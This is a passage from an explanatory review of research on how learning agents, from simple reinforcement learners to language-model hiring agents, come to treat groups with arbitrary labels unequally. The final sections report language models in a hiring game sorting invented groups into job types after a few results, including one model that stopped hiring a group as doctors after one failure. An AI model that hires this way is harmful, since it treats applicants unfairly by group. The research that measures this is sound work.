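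Axtell and colleagues also show that the equal split wins in the very long run if memories are long, the population is large compared with memory, and random choices are rare. A run of random choices can overturn any norm, but the run needed to overturn the equal split is less likely. Reaching the equal split can take an extremely long time, however. Even with only ten agents of each color and a memory of ten, they found escapes from the class system too rare to study systematically. A dark agent with a memory of 20 would stop claiming 70% only after about six of its last 20 light opponents had claimed half.

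### Why the smaller group often loses

In these simulations, the two colors are equally numerous and either can end up with the larger share. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) made one group smaller and kept the agents otherwise identical. With 18 purple agents and 2 teal ones meeting at random, a teal agent meets the other color nine times as often as a purple agent does. Teal agents therefore learn how to deal with purple agents long before purple agents learn much about teal ones.

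Fast learning can be a disadvantage in bargaining. O'Connor compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other can still swerve. This is called the "Red King effect", a term from biology for a species gaining by evolving more slowly than its partner. Bruner first described the effect for social groups in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*.

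Whether the minority loses depends on what it learns to do first. O'Connor's agents begin with random claims. If the majority's first claims are spread evenly over the three options, a minority agent can expect these average earnings:

| Possible claims | Lowest claim earns | Claiming 5 earns | Highest claim earns | Group that more often ends up with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Majority |
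| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Minority |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Minority |

When the low claim earns more than the high one, the minority, which learns faster, drifts toward low claims, and the majority then learns that it can make high ones. When the high claim earns more, the minority gets the advantage, but this effect is weaker because both groups usually end up claiming 5. In simulations with 20 agents and claims of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the majority became almost certain to get the larger share as it grew.

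Caution makes the minority's position worse. When O'Connor's agents valued each extra coin less than the one before, the minority also tended to lose in the game with claims of 2, 5 and 8. Initial suspicion, meaning that agents may open with the high claim when they first meet the other color, has a similar effect. In the game with claims of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90%, the majority got the larger share in about 20% of runs without suspicion and about 85% of runs with the highest level of suspicion.

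Experiments with people also provide some evidence. In *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) ran 14 trials with 112 participants. Members of minority groups ended up with fewer resources, a result the researchers regard as suggestive.

Group size matters only because it changes how quickly each side reacts, and other differences can do the same. O'Connor cites a proof by Young that the group with the shorter memory gets less in the long run. A reinforcement learner with a higher learning rate forgets faster, so it might also get less, though these models do not test this. A programmer who wants both colors to be equally likely to get the smaller share may also need to give the groups the same learning rate, not just the same size.

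### Hawks, doves and an irrelevant trait

*The emergence of discrimination due to miscategorization* (Yasar, 2024) studies agents that fight over a prize instead of naming shares. In this Hawk-Dove game, an agent can attack (hawk) or hold back (dove). Two doves share the prize, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. If both attack, the winner gets the prize and the loser takes a penalty larger than the prize.

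Each of the 240 agents has two visible traits, one linked to fighting strength and one irrelevant to it. Some agents ignore both traits when they judge an opponent, some notice only the relevant one, and some notice both. Agents tend to copy whichever of these habits is earning more. A few agents leave each round, and their replacements are more likely to have the combinations of traits that have done well.

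Over 1,000 runs, opponents attacked agents with one version of the irrelevant trait more often than agents with the other, but which version varied from run to run. The gap was largest when the penalty for fighting was small. When the penalty was large, agents that ignored both traits had an advantage because they settled into peaceful behavior sooner.

Yasar measures the gap as an absolute difference, which is never negative, so chance alone would produce some of it. Runs in which no agent notices the irrelevant trait would show how much of the gap is due to chance. The dark and light agents in Axtell and colleagues' simulations had no prior differences between groups, although Yasar calls the new study the first to show discrimination emerging without them.

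The mechanism is partly a convention about who yields and partly a sampling trap. Agents start out certain that they will win, and they revise this belief only after a fight. One early loss to a group cuts the estimated chance of beating that group from 100% to 50%. If the agent then backs down from the group, it avoids the fights that could correct its estimate.

### Threats in pay negotiations

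In the demand game, the agents make their claims once and have no other options. Real negotiators can make counteroffers or walk away, but Kamp and Fish show that equally good workers can still receive unequal pay when they have these options.

In the model, a firm and a candidate bargain over a surplus of 1, and a coin toss decides who proposes first. Each rejected offer reduces the value of a later agreement by a factor δ. Either side can leave and look for another partner, but leaving is worth only a fraction τ of what that agent usually gets. There are two types of candidates, equally skilled and entitled to the same terms. They differ only in the bargaining strategy they follow and expect others to follow.

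Suppose δ is 0.9, τ is 0.4, and the types are equally common. In the most unequal equilibrium, favored candidates get 71% of the surplus on average and disfavored candidates get 8%. Disfavored candidates accept this because they expect equally poor terms elsewhere. Leaving is worth only about 0.03 to them, but 0.24 to the firm. If a disfavored candidate asks for more than usual, the firm rejects the proposal and offers the candidate no more than they would get by leaving. The firm can do this without hurting itself, so the candidate has no reason to ask for more.

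Both types would have the same bargaining power if everyone expected the same terms for both. Their outside options differ only because they expect different pay, and their pay differs because their outside options do. Firms could use a color to identify which terms apply to whom, although the model works without one.

Kamp and Fish's result about learners, mentioned earlier, comes from a simpler game with one firm, one candidate and at most two rounds. After each game, the learning algorithm receives the payoff that every other strategy would have earned against the strategy the opponent used. In one example, two candidates learn separately and differ only in their starting strategies. A firm first offers each of them half the surplus. If the surplus can be divided only into sixteenths, one candidate ends up with 1/16 and the other with 15/16.

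This shows that learning can preserve and enlarge an arbitrary difference in starting behavior, but not how a whole group would come to share the same starting behavior. If every teal agent began with its own random strategy, some would do well and others badly, and we wouldn't expect an overall gap between the colors. A group gap would be more likely if all teal agents used one network, because they would all start with the same strategy.

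### Who loses if the convention changes

If the split changes from 7–3 to 5–5, a purple agent gets two fewer coins every time it meets a teal one, so purple agents have a reason to resist the change. In Coate and Loury's investment model, by contrast, nobody loses when the disadvantaged group moves to the better outcome.

If a designer rewarded the agents for their combined earnings, the agents would still have no reason to prefer the equal split, because both splits total ten coins.

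Beliefs about ability play no part in the demand game. Purple agents ask for 7 without believing that teal agents are less capable, so proof that the groups are equally capable would not change their demand.

The disadvantaged group can still break the convention if enough of its members stop asking for 3. Suppose a share s of teal agents starts asking for 5. A purple agent then earns 7 × (1 − s) on average by asking for 7 and always gets 5 by asking for 5, so it does better asking for 5 once s exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Until then, each teal agent that asks for 5 gets nothing instead of 3 from every purple agent that still asks for 7. It would do better to keep asking for 3 while others ask for 5, just as each employer in the investment model would rather let others be lenient first.

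### From simple rules to modern reinforcement learning

Axtell and colleagues' agents and O'Connor's agents all have the payoff table, record what their opponents did and calculate the best reply. A typical reinforcement learner has no payoff table and learns only from what its own claims have earned.

Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reran the class model with agents of this kind. Each agent keeps a preference for each claim, which fades a little with every game and rises by whatever the claim earns when the agent makes it:

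new preference = (1 − γ) × old preference + reward

The agent then chooses a claim by Boltzmann exploration, which makes claims with higher preferences more likely. With 100 agents of each color, the unequal norm was stable once established. If one color started out leaning toward high claims, it could end up always claiming 70% while the other always claimed 30%. But this outcome never arose from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concludes that learning can reinforce and preserve discrimination between groups but does not create it.

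This counts against the idea that any reward learner will turn a meaningless label into a class system. But the result may depend on the settings. Among 100 agents with separate random starts, chance leanings mostly cancel out. The agents also nearly stop exploring once they settle on a claim. With Weisbuch's parameter values, an agent that has settled on 30% tries something else about once in 80,000 choices, so individual habits may become fixed before a group norm can form.

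Modern reinforcement learning agents can develop arbitrary rules about who yields, at least between individuals. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained populations of six neural-network agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts an agent's policy directly. The agents played chicken in random pairs. An agent that attacked a yielding opponent earned 5, and the opponent lost 2. If both attacked, each lost 10, and if both yielded, they earned nothing. Each agent could see only which opponent it faced.

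The rewards didn't favor any particular agent, but the agents still learned who should yield to whom, and 300 populations formed 248 different hierarchies. All but 17 of these hierarchies were free of cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Rachum and colleagues gradually removed information about the opponent's identity and showed that the hierarchies depended on it.

These were rules between individuals, though, and a group convention is harder to reach because many learners have to settle on which group gets the larger share. If the agents saw only color, "purple attacks, teal yields" would be an equilibrium between the groups, but two purple agents would have no label to determine which of them yields. *The emergence of social inequality* (Oliveira, 2023) used a standard reinforcement-learning method in a sharing game and found lasting inequality between classes.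 However, those classes were network positions with different numbers of neighbors, not arbitrary labels.

A color may not be an arbitrary label for agents that learn from images. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), four equal-sized groups of agents each preferred a different color of berry. The brightness of the colors determined which berry the whole population came to favor. If purple agents stood out more than teal ones, a similar effect could determine which group gets 7, and the programmer might mistake it for chance.

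## What have deep reinforcement learning experiments found?

Most of the learners described so far choose from a short list of options and store a number for each. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that can turn a raw image of a game into an action. The agents have to learn which parts of the image matter, and color is one of the easiest features to pick out. Since 2021, a few research teams have assigned such agents group colors and measured how much the agents rely on those colors.

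### The boat race

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues based their boat race on the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player also cooperates. In their numerical example, two cooperators score 3 each, a defector always scores 1, and a cooperator paired with a defector scores 0.

Six players stand on a riverbank with three boats and try to reach apples on the far side. Each boat needs two rowers. A rower can paddle, which works well if the partner paddles too, or flail, which is slow but doesn't depend on the partner. Flailing also takes half a point from a paddling partner. If three of the other five players paddle, a player who paddles earns about 800 points over eight races, and one who flails earns about 490.

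Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge, a pattern of four dark or light pixels that identifies it. The badges change after each episode (a series of two or eight races), but the colors don't. An agent can learn over many episodes how purple players tend to behave, but in every new episode it has to relearn which individuals cooperate.

The researchers first trained some bots always to paddle (cooperate) and others always to flail (defect), then froze them so they stopped learning. Each new agent trained with 20 of these bots, ten purple and ten teal. Ten of the 20 were cooperators, and only the link between color and behavior varied. It ranged from all purple bots cooperating and all teal bots defecting to the reverse, with nine mixtures in between.

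Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms, each with and without a memory module that lets the agent use what happened earlier in the episode. After 1.5 billion training steps, they tested each agent for 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose color was unrelated to their behavior.

Choosing by color is a poor strategy in that test. With half of the partners cooperating and the payoffs above, the researchers' formulas give these average earnings per episode:

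| How the agent chooses partners | 2 races | 8 races |
|---|---|---|
| By color every time | 3 | 12 |
| By color, but keeps a partner that cooperates | 3.75 | 21 |
| By color at first, then picks cooperators after watching everyone row | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Knows the cooperators from the start | 6 | 24 |

### Measuring the choice between color and behavior

To see which strategy the agents had learned, the researchers counted how often each one shared a boat with purple cooperators (PC), purple defectors (PD), teal cooperators (TC) and teal defectors (TD). They combined the counts into a discrimination index:

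index = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

The first two terms grow when the agent favors a color, and the last two when it favors a type of behavior. Suppose that in the last race of 50 episodes, an agent rows with 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 5 teal defectors. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it had rowed with 20 cooperators and 5 defectors of each color, the index would be −30. An agent that picks partners at random usually scores between −10 and 10, and one that always chooses by color usually scores between 28 and 48.

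The average scores were:

| Agents | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No memory, 8 races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, 8 races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The last two rows look close to random because they average many agents, including some that trained where color predicted little or nothing. Agents from the communities with the strongest correlations scored close to the maximum for choosing by color.

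Memory helped less than the researchers expected. An agent with memory could have kept a cooperative partner or watched how the others rowed, but most behaved more like the first row of the earnings table than the second. Longer episodes helped more. Agents that trained with eight races per episode relied less on color even in the first race, before they could know anything about the individuals.

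In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the eight-race version with 600 test episodes per agent. They reversed the sign of the index, so negative scores in this paper mean choosing by color. The agents again relied on color, and those without memory did so most. They rowed with their previous partner in about a third of races, compared with the fifth expected from random choice, and the researchers saw no sign that they were seeking out particular individuals.

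Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give two reasons why agents trained to maximize reward earned less than they could have. The first is that recognizing good rowers by their badges is a hard visual task. The second is that once an agent has learned that purple partners are better on average, it mostly rows with them, which confirms the rule and leaves little experience from which to learn a better one. The researchers call this policy self-reinforcing and compare it to confirmation bias.

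### A gradual response where theory predicted a jump

The index of color preference rose roughly in a straight line with the strength of the correlation between color and cooperation. Theory predicts a jump from no preference to a complete one as soon as the agent can detect any correlation. If six of the ten purple bots cooperate and only four of the ten teal ones do, for example, an agent that knows nothing else should choose purple whenever it can.

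Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents responded gradually because they were hedging. Each episode includes only five bots from the community, so a weak correlation often fails to hold among those five. A learner whose choices depend smoothly on the difference in reward, as in Boltzmann exploration, would also respond gradually.

This matters because self-fulfilling discrimination needs a strong reaction from the decision-maker. In the worked example, the trained share of a group rises from 33% to 60% when employers switch from strict to lenient. Two stable outcomes can exist only if, at some point, a 10-percentage-point rise in the trained share makes employers raise their acceptance rate for workers with unclear results by at least 37.5 points.

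Suppose employers instead responded gradually, accepting 40% of unclear results when they believed 40% of the group had trained, 50% when they believed 50% had, and so on. The only outcome would then be that about 45% of each group trained, and an accidental gap between the colors would close. A hiring agent might react more sharply than the rowers did, because it sees one worker at a time and its choice is simple. But the boat race gives some reason to doubt that neural-network learners switch as abruptly as Coate and Loury's employers.

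### Partners that cannot respond

The boat race is good evidence of an inherited correlation, which the agents kept using even when doing so reduced their reward. It can't show self-fulfilling discrimination, because a teal cooperator that nobody chose remained a cooperator. The agents' habit of choosing by color reinforced itself, but the difference between the groups stayed as the researchers had set it.

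The study includes one condition without biased data. In one of the eleven communities, color was unrelated to behavior from the start. Agents trained there did not develop a color preference, and their index in the last race was slightly negative, meaning they relied on behavior a little more than on color. However, this condition involved only about four agents of each type, and the bots still couldn't respond to how the agents treated them.

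### Preferring the familiar color

Color can also affect an agent's choices when it doesn't indicate quality. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue agents that began with random networks. The agents collected colored resources and could then interact in pairs, where both earned more if they had collected similar resources. Red and blue agents followed the same rules and earned the same rewards.

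The agents differed only in whom they met. Half of an agent's episodes included only agents of its own color. The other half took place on a mixed server, where the color split ranged from 8:0 to 4:4 depending on the condition. Across both kinds of episode, about 21% of an agent's fellow players had the other color when the mixed split was 6:2, and 29% when it was 4:4.

To measure bias, Köster and colleagues regularly took a frozen copy of each agent and let it choose between a red and a blue partner, neither of which could move. The copies preferred their own color. This preference was strongest when the groups never met and weaker the more they mixed. The researchers report that it emerged early and declined slowly as training continued in every condition with some contact. With enough contact, it eventually disappeared.

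Several variations help to explain the effect:

- When a wall separated the groups, the agents could see the other color but not interact with it, and the bias stayed very high.
- When most agents were placed in a cell with one agent of the other color, so that they had hardly anyone else to interact with, the bias disappeared.
- When the two colors were similar shades of purple, the bias was smaller.

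The groups might also have developed different habits, such as collecting different resources, which would have made partners of the same color more rewarding. To rule this out, the researchers ran a version with only one kind of resource. They attribute the bias to familiarity.

In the most extreme conditions, the result is unsurprising because an agent that has never interacted with a blue player has had no chance to learn that blue players are worth approaching. More informatively, the preference also appeared in groups that met regularly, and ordinary contact removed it.

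Another experiment shows how one bad partner can damage a whole group's reputation. Each agent had a single distinctive pixel, and one agent in each group made its partners wait longer after an interaction. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid this individual in their own group but were worse at recognizing its counterpart in the other group. In runs where this difference was larger, the bias against the other color also tended to be larger (correlation about 0.6 in each of two sets of 13 runs).

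This resembles a sampling trap, but the agents can't fully avoid the other color, so they get the experience they need to correct themselves. Each group also prefers its own color, so neither is consistently worse off. The researchers, not the agents' choices, created the difference in exposure.

But those choices can also limit contact. Köster and colleagues trained some agents only in evenly mixed groups and then placed them among biased agents. The newcomers ended up interacting more with their own color, because an interaction depends on what both agents do. *Emergent in-group bias* (Miletitch and Raviv, 2026) studies the same question in robot swarms.

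### When both sides learn

In the trading game of Gelpí and colleagues, the traders and the market that predicts their sales learn together. The first study, a baseline, comes close to a test without biased data. Each trader had a random code of 16 binary digits, unrelated to its skill. Any digit could have become a group label, but none did. The market learned to recognize individual traders, and its predictions matched their skills 95% of the time.

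This is evidence that mutual learning does not always turn a meaningless mark into a stereotype. But the traders' fixed skills made a stereotype less likely to form. A skilled woodcutter succeeded in 75% of its attempts to collect wood and only 25% of its attempts to mine stone, so it had a strong reason to sell wood whatever other traders expected at first. Workers who can all choose whether to train don't have fixed skills that outweigh expectations in this way.

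When the researchers made three of the digits correlate with skill, the market relied on this group label because it was quicker to learn, although the market could still have learned about every trader individually. With 30 traders, the market still made correct predictions for most traders who specialized in their group's less common skill, but with 600, it treated such traders almost entirely according to their group.

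The strongest evidence for a feedback loop comes from the end of the experiment. Gelpí and colleagues replaced all the traders with ones whose skills were unrelated to their group, then replaced the market with an untrained network that had no expectations. The new network learned the same stereotypes because the traders were still behaving as they had learned to under the old market. By then, the traders were earning less in total than before the replacements.

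People reacted in similar ways when they played against recordings of the artificial agents. Players whom the recorded agents expected to sell the resource they were bad at collecting had about a tenth the odds of other players of selling the one they were good at. Those who played against a recording made after all the traders had been replaced mistook a difference in behavior for a difference in ability, and overestimated the share of a group's members who had its typical skill by 19 percentage points on average.

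Simpler learners can use a label that starts out meaningless. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, arbitrary markers helped reinforcement learners coordinate when two conventions were equally good, but became irrelevant when one convention was better. This is only suggestive evidence that both groups would reach the outcome that is better for everyone in Coate and Loury's market, because workers and employers there can't reach it by changing their behavior one at a time.

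### Reputation among unequal groups

No agent in these experiments gives up reward to become a better partner. In research on reputation, an agent can give up reward to help another, and this affects whether others later help it. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this in a population of 45 majority and 5 minority agents that are otherwise identical. The agents store their learned values in a table instead of using deep networks. In each encounter, one agent decides whether to give up some reward so that the other gains more. It sees only whether the other's reputation is good or bad and whether they belong to the same group.

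A fixed rule, called a social norm, then updates the donor's reputation. Under "image scoring", helping is good and refusing is bad. Under "stern judging", helping an agent with a good reputation and refusing one with a bad reputation are good, and doing the opposite is bad. Encounters within a group and between groups can have different norms, which gives 256 combinations.

In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) ran each simulation 50 times, with 250,000 encounters per run. When stern judging applied to everyone, the learners cooperated at a high rate and both groups earned similar amounts. When stern judging applied within groups and image scoring between them, populations could still learn fair cooperation, but often only the majority received the benefits.

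The norm distinguishes only between "same group" and "different group", without naming either group, but it affects the two groups very differently. About 90% of the agents a majority member can meet belong to its own group, compared with 8% for a minority member. A rule that looks neutral can therefore favor the larger group, even though the agents have the same abilities and start without any history.

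Some other norms that support fair cooperation in theory also failed to produce it reliably among the learners, even when the benefit was ten times the cost. As in Blume's model, knowing the equilibria isn't enough to predict how learners will end up behaving.

Helping in this game is a little like investing in Coate and Loury's model. If others refuse to help minority agents no matter how those agents behave, minority agents have no reason to build a good reputation. But reputations in this game have an error rate of only 1%, so agents don't need to use group membership as evidence about an individual. The researchers also set the norm in advance, so the agents don't learn for themselves how to judge each other.

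Later work has only begun to fill this gap. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) examines the reputations of whole groups, but uses evolutionary theory rather than deep learning. Chiva Gil's *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists populations of identical agents among the common assumptions that research still has to relax. For language models, *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that no reputation study has tested an individual's record against its group membership.

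### The experiment that is still missing

A decisive experiment would use reinforcement learning agents as both the employers and the workers in Coate and Loury's market, with the workers choosing whether to pay for training. With the payoffs from the worked example, the theory predicts that if the groups settle into different outcomes, about 60% of one group and 33% of the other will train.

The researcher would assign the colors at random and make the groups equal in size, learning rate and visibility. Each worker would also get a second mark that no agent can see. Any gap between groups defined by this hidden mark would be due to chance, so a gap between the colors would have to be larger to be meaningful.

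The experiment would need many runs with different random seeds, because each run can end differently. If none of 100 runs ends in lasting inequality, the true rate is probably below 3%. If 100 runs end unequally, blue should be the disadvantaged color in roughly 40 to 60 of them. A second set of runs should start in the unequal outcome, since learners might be able to stay there even if they can't reach it on their own.

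Researchers can tell the four sources of unequal treatment apart with two tests, and self-fulfilling discrimination must pass both. Each test freezes one side and replaces the other with untrained agents. In the first, researchers freeze employers that are strict with blue workers and lenient with green ones. New workers should then learn to train less often when they are blue, which would show that unequal treatment causes the difference in training. In the second, researchers freeze the workers instead. New employers should then learn the same unequal standards from scratch, which would show that the difference in training justifies the unequal treatment.

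Swapping the workers' colors midway is another way to check whether the groups really differ in training. Each worker keeps what it has learned but now carries the other color. If the groups do differ, employers that accept unclear results from green workers will suddenly go from earning 0.29 on each one to losing 0.18. If the groups are equally qualified, the swap won't affect the employers' earnings. Afterwards, the disadvantage stays with the color if the workers learn faster than the employers, and follows the workers if the employers learn faster.

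The four sources would leave different traces:

| Source | Trial hires of blue workers show | New employers facing frozen workers | Right after the colors are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited correlation | They are as qualified as green ones | Treat the colors alike | Employers still reject blue, and earn the same |
| Sampling trap | They are as qualified as green ones | Usually treat the colors alike, but may fall into a new trap | Employers still reject blue, and earn the same |
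| Convention about shares | They are as qualified, but ask for less | Learn the same unequal split | Demands clash and deals fail |
| Self-fulfilling belief | Fewer of them are qualified | Become strict with blue again | Employers lose money on green workers |

An inherited correlation and a sampling trap look alike in the table, but differ across runs. The same color loses every time with an inherited correlation, while either color can lose with a sampling trap. The gap from an inherited correlation also doesn't appear if the employers start untrained. A convention about shares can arise only if workers and employers bargain over pay, so testing for it requires a version of the market without a fixed wage.

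A sampling trap can turn into a self-fulfilling belief, and a researcher who applied these checks only at the end of a run would miss how the belief began. The experiment should therefore save copies of all the agents at regular intervals and run the checks on each set.

Simulating this market would not take much computing power. The first boat-race study used about 30,000 GPU hours, mainly because its agents had to learn from images. Workers and employers in this market could use small tables of values, as Smit and Santos's agents did, so an ordinary computer could run the simulation with hundreds of random seeds.

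## Do language-model agents invent group stereotypes?

The artificial learners in the experiments so far started out knowing nothing and changed their stored values or network weights as they received rewards. An agent built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its weights stay fixed while it plays a game. It adapts only through in-context learning, which means that each answer depends on everything written earlier in the conversation.

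### Learning inside one conversation

Wu and colleagues turned the human hiring game into a conversation, keeping its jobs, groups and 90% success rate. In the first message, they told the model that it was a hiring consultant in Toma City and promised it a bonus for good recommendations. In each of 40 rounds, they gave it a vacancy and one applicant from each group (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The model picked an applicant, and the next message showed whether the hire earned a point.

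The reward here is only a sentence in the transcript and doesn't update any stored estimate. A new conversation contains nothing from the last one unless someone pastes in the old transcript. Developers do train models such as OpenAI's o3 with reinforcement learning, but that training ends before the game starts.

A programmer who builds a reinforcement learner chooses its learning rate and how often it explores. When a language model plays this game, its earlier training incidentally determines how strongly it reacts to one failed hire and how readily it tries another group.

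A language model can also react much faster than the boat-race agents, which needed 1.5 billion training steps. It may change its hiring after a single message. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a model that learned that one of its hires had failed as a doctor. It then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and gave the group jobs as janitors instead. A language model can also respond to a reward it has never received if its instructions describe one.

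### How strongly the models sorted the groups

Wu and colleagues divide the 20 jobs into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rank high on both, for example, and janitors and cashiers rank low on both. They call their 0-to-2 scale of sorting the stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' hires

Entropy measures how evenly a group's hires are spread across the four job types. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the types, where p is the share of the group's hires in each type. It is 2 if the hires are spread evenly, 1 if they are split equally between two types and 0 if they are all in one. A group with seven hires in one type and one in each of the others has an entropy of 1.36, so it contributes a score of 2 − 1.36 = 0.64.

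The last column of this table translates each score into a simple pattern, in which every group has one main job type and its other hires are spread evenly over the remaining three:

| Who hires | Stratification index | Share of a group's hires in its main job type |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Frontier models, on average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

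Random choice scores above zero because a group with only about ten hires rarely gets an even spread.

The index can be low even when hiring is unfair. A model that hired a Tufa for every vacancy would score close to zero, because the Tufa would be spread over all four job types, even though the other three groups would never get a job.

Within a family of models, the newer and larger ones generally sorted the groups more. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. If an Aima has done well as a doctor, a strong model recommends an Aima for the next similar job, while a weak one may choose almost at random. On standard bias tests, by contrast, newer models do better. Those tests consist of isolated questions, so they can't detect a bias that develops over 40 decisions.

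Repeating whatever worked first doesn't fully explain o3's score, though. A program that picks a random group for each job type and sticks with it scores only about 1.3 on average, because two job types will often go to the same group. To reach 1.83, a model has to give nearly every group a job type of its own. The instructions may encourage this, since a reader could easily take the task to be a matching puzzle. They contain four villages, jobs listed in four sets and a remark that jobs may require different kinds of skills, and the village is the only thing the model learns about an applicant.

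The work was presented on July 7, 2026, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in the session *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability*. The January 2026 version covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o3, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, and several Llama and Qwen models. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, counts 15 models in the published study. According to Tech Brew, the newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A limited search found no repeat of the experiment on models released later in 2026, so whether the trend has continued is unclear.

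### Did the stereotypes come from the training data?

If a model had learned from its training data to associate "Tufa" with medicine, it would make the Tufa doctors in every run. If job assignments depend on luck in the early rounds, the Tufa should be doctors in some runs and janitors in others. Wu and colleagues therefore measure how much the mix of jobs a group receives differs between runs, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

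A comparison experiment replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones stereotypically associated with them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again sorted the applicants strongly, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52. But the variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing stereotypes they already had. In a version about resettling refugees, which used the names of four peoples from Russia with very small populations, the variation was 0.43 to 0.59.

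Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it sorted the invented groups more than any other non-reasoning model, but its variation between runs was only 0.30. Some results with real ethnic groups were just as low, so part of its sorting may not have come from luck in the game.

Wu and colleagues found the same in a second check. They asked each model to fill a single vacancy, with no earlier results to go on, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. The index over each model's 400 choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because all of these scores are below the random baseline of 0.25, the researchers conclude that the models started without any link between groups and jobs.

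That baseline is too high, however, because it applies to 40 hires. Random choices come out more even in larger samples, and 400 of them would score only about 0.02. Models that reasoned before answering scored between 0.03 and 0.08, which is fairly close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 without reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19. These models seem to have had slight leanings from the start, but they are far too weak to explain scores above 1 in the full game.

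Neither check can rule out that the models inherited the habit of sorting groups by job. A model might have learned from human writing that different peoples tend to do different work, but not which work each of these four should do. It would then look for a pattern and fill in the details from the first few results, so the arrangement would differ from run to run.

Research on human bias could itself be a source of such habits. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen tended to follow what others do, even when the prompt reported human behavior that clearly revealed nothing about people's real preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in language models' answers. Psychologists had published the Toma City game before many of these models appeared, so some models'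 training data may include descriptions of how people play it. The models also sorted groups in the refugee version, which changes the names and story. This shows that they were not simply recalling the published game, but a general habit would carry over to new stories too.

A reinforcement learner that starts with random weights can't have inherited a tendency to form stereotypes from human examples. The language-model results are good evidence that a particular stereotype can arise by chance, but weaker evidence that the tendency itself can develop without those examples.

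### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried many changes to see what would make the models hire more evenly.

Asking models to reason before each answer lowered the index for most frontier models, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Qwen 2.5 72B's index fell to the human range. All the models still sorted far more than random hiring would.

Raising the temperature, which makes less likely answers more common as Boltzmann exploration does, did little to reduce sorting. At a temperature of 1.5, only Qwen 2.5 72B sorted significantly less, and its score of 0.91 was still above the human score. This is probably because the models already gave one choice a very high probability. A model that picks one group 99% of the time at a temperature of 1 will still pick it about 94% of the time at 1.5. The higher temperature could not be combined with written reasoning because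 the models produced gibberish after seven to ten rounds.

The sorting didn't depend on the game's points or on its story. In the refugee version and one about assigning conscripts to military camps, the models were told to make successful placements but earned no points. Their sorting scores averaged 1.13 and 1.26, respectively. Sorting also changed little when two of the models acted through a software tool, as many AI agents do. GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

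#### More failures

The models sorted less when only 10% of hires succeeded, especially when they reasoned first. The low success rate gave more reason to keep trying other groups, as people did in the human version of the game. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without reasoning and 0.31 with it. But only two combinations of model and reasoning setting fell below the random baseline: GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with it. The researchers left out the reasoning models, such as o3, because of the cost.

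A 10% success rate for every job is also unrealistic. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. GPT-4o then scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

#### More facts about each person

In the refugee version, the researchers added facts about each applicant, choosing them at random. On average, the index fell by these amounts:

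| Added facts | Drop in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair color | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that facts relevant to the decision help more than irrelevant ones. The averages only partly support this, because tattoo shape helped as much as age. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 with the extra facts, while most other models came close to random assignment.

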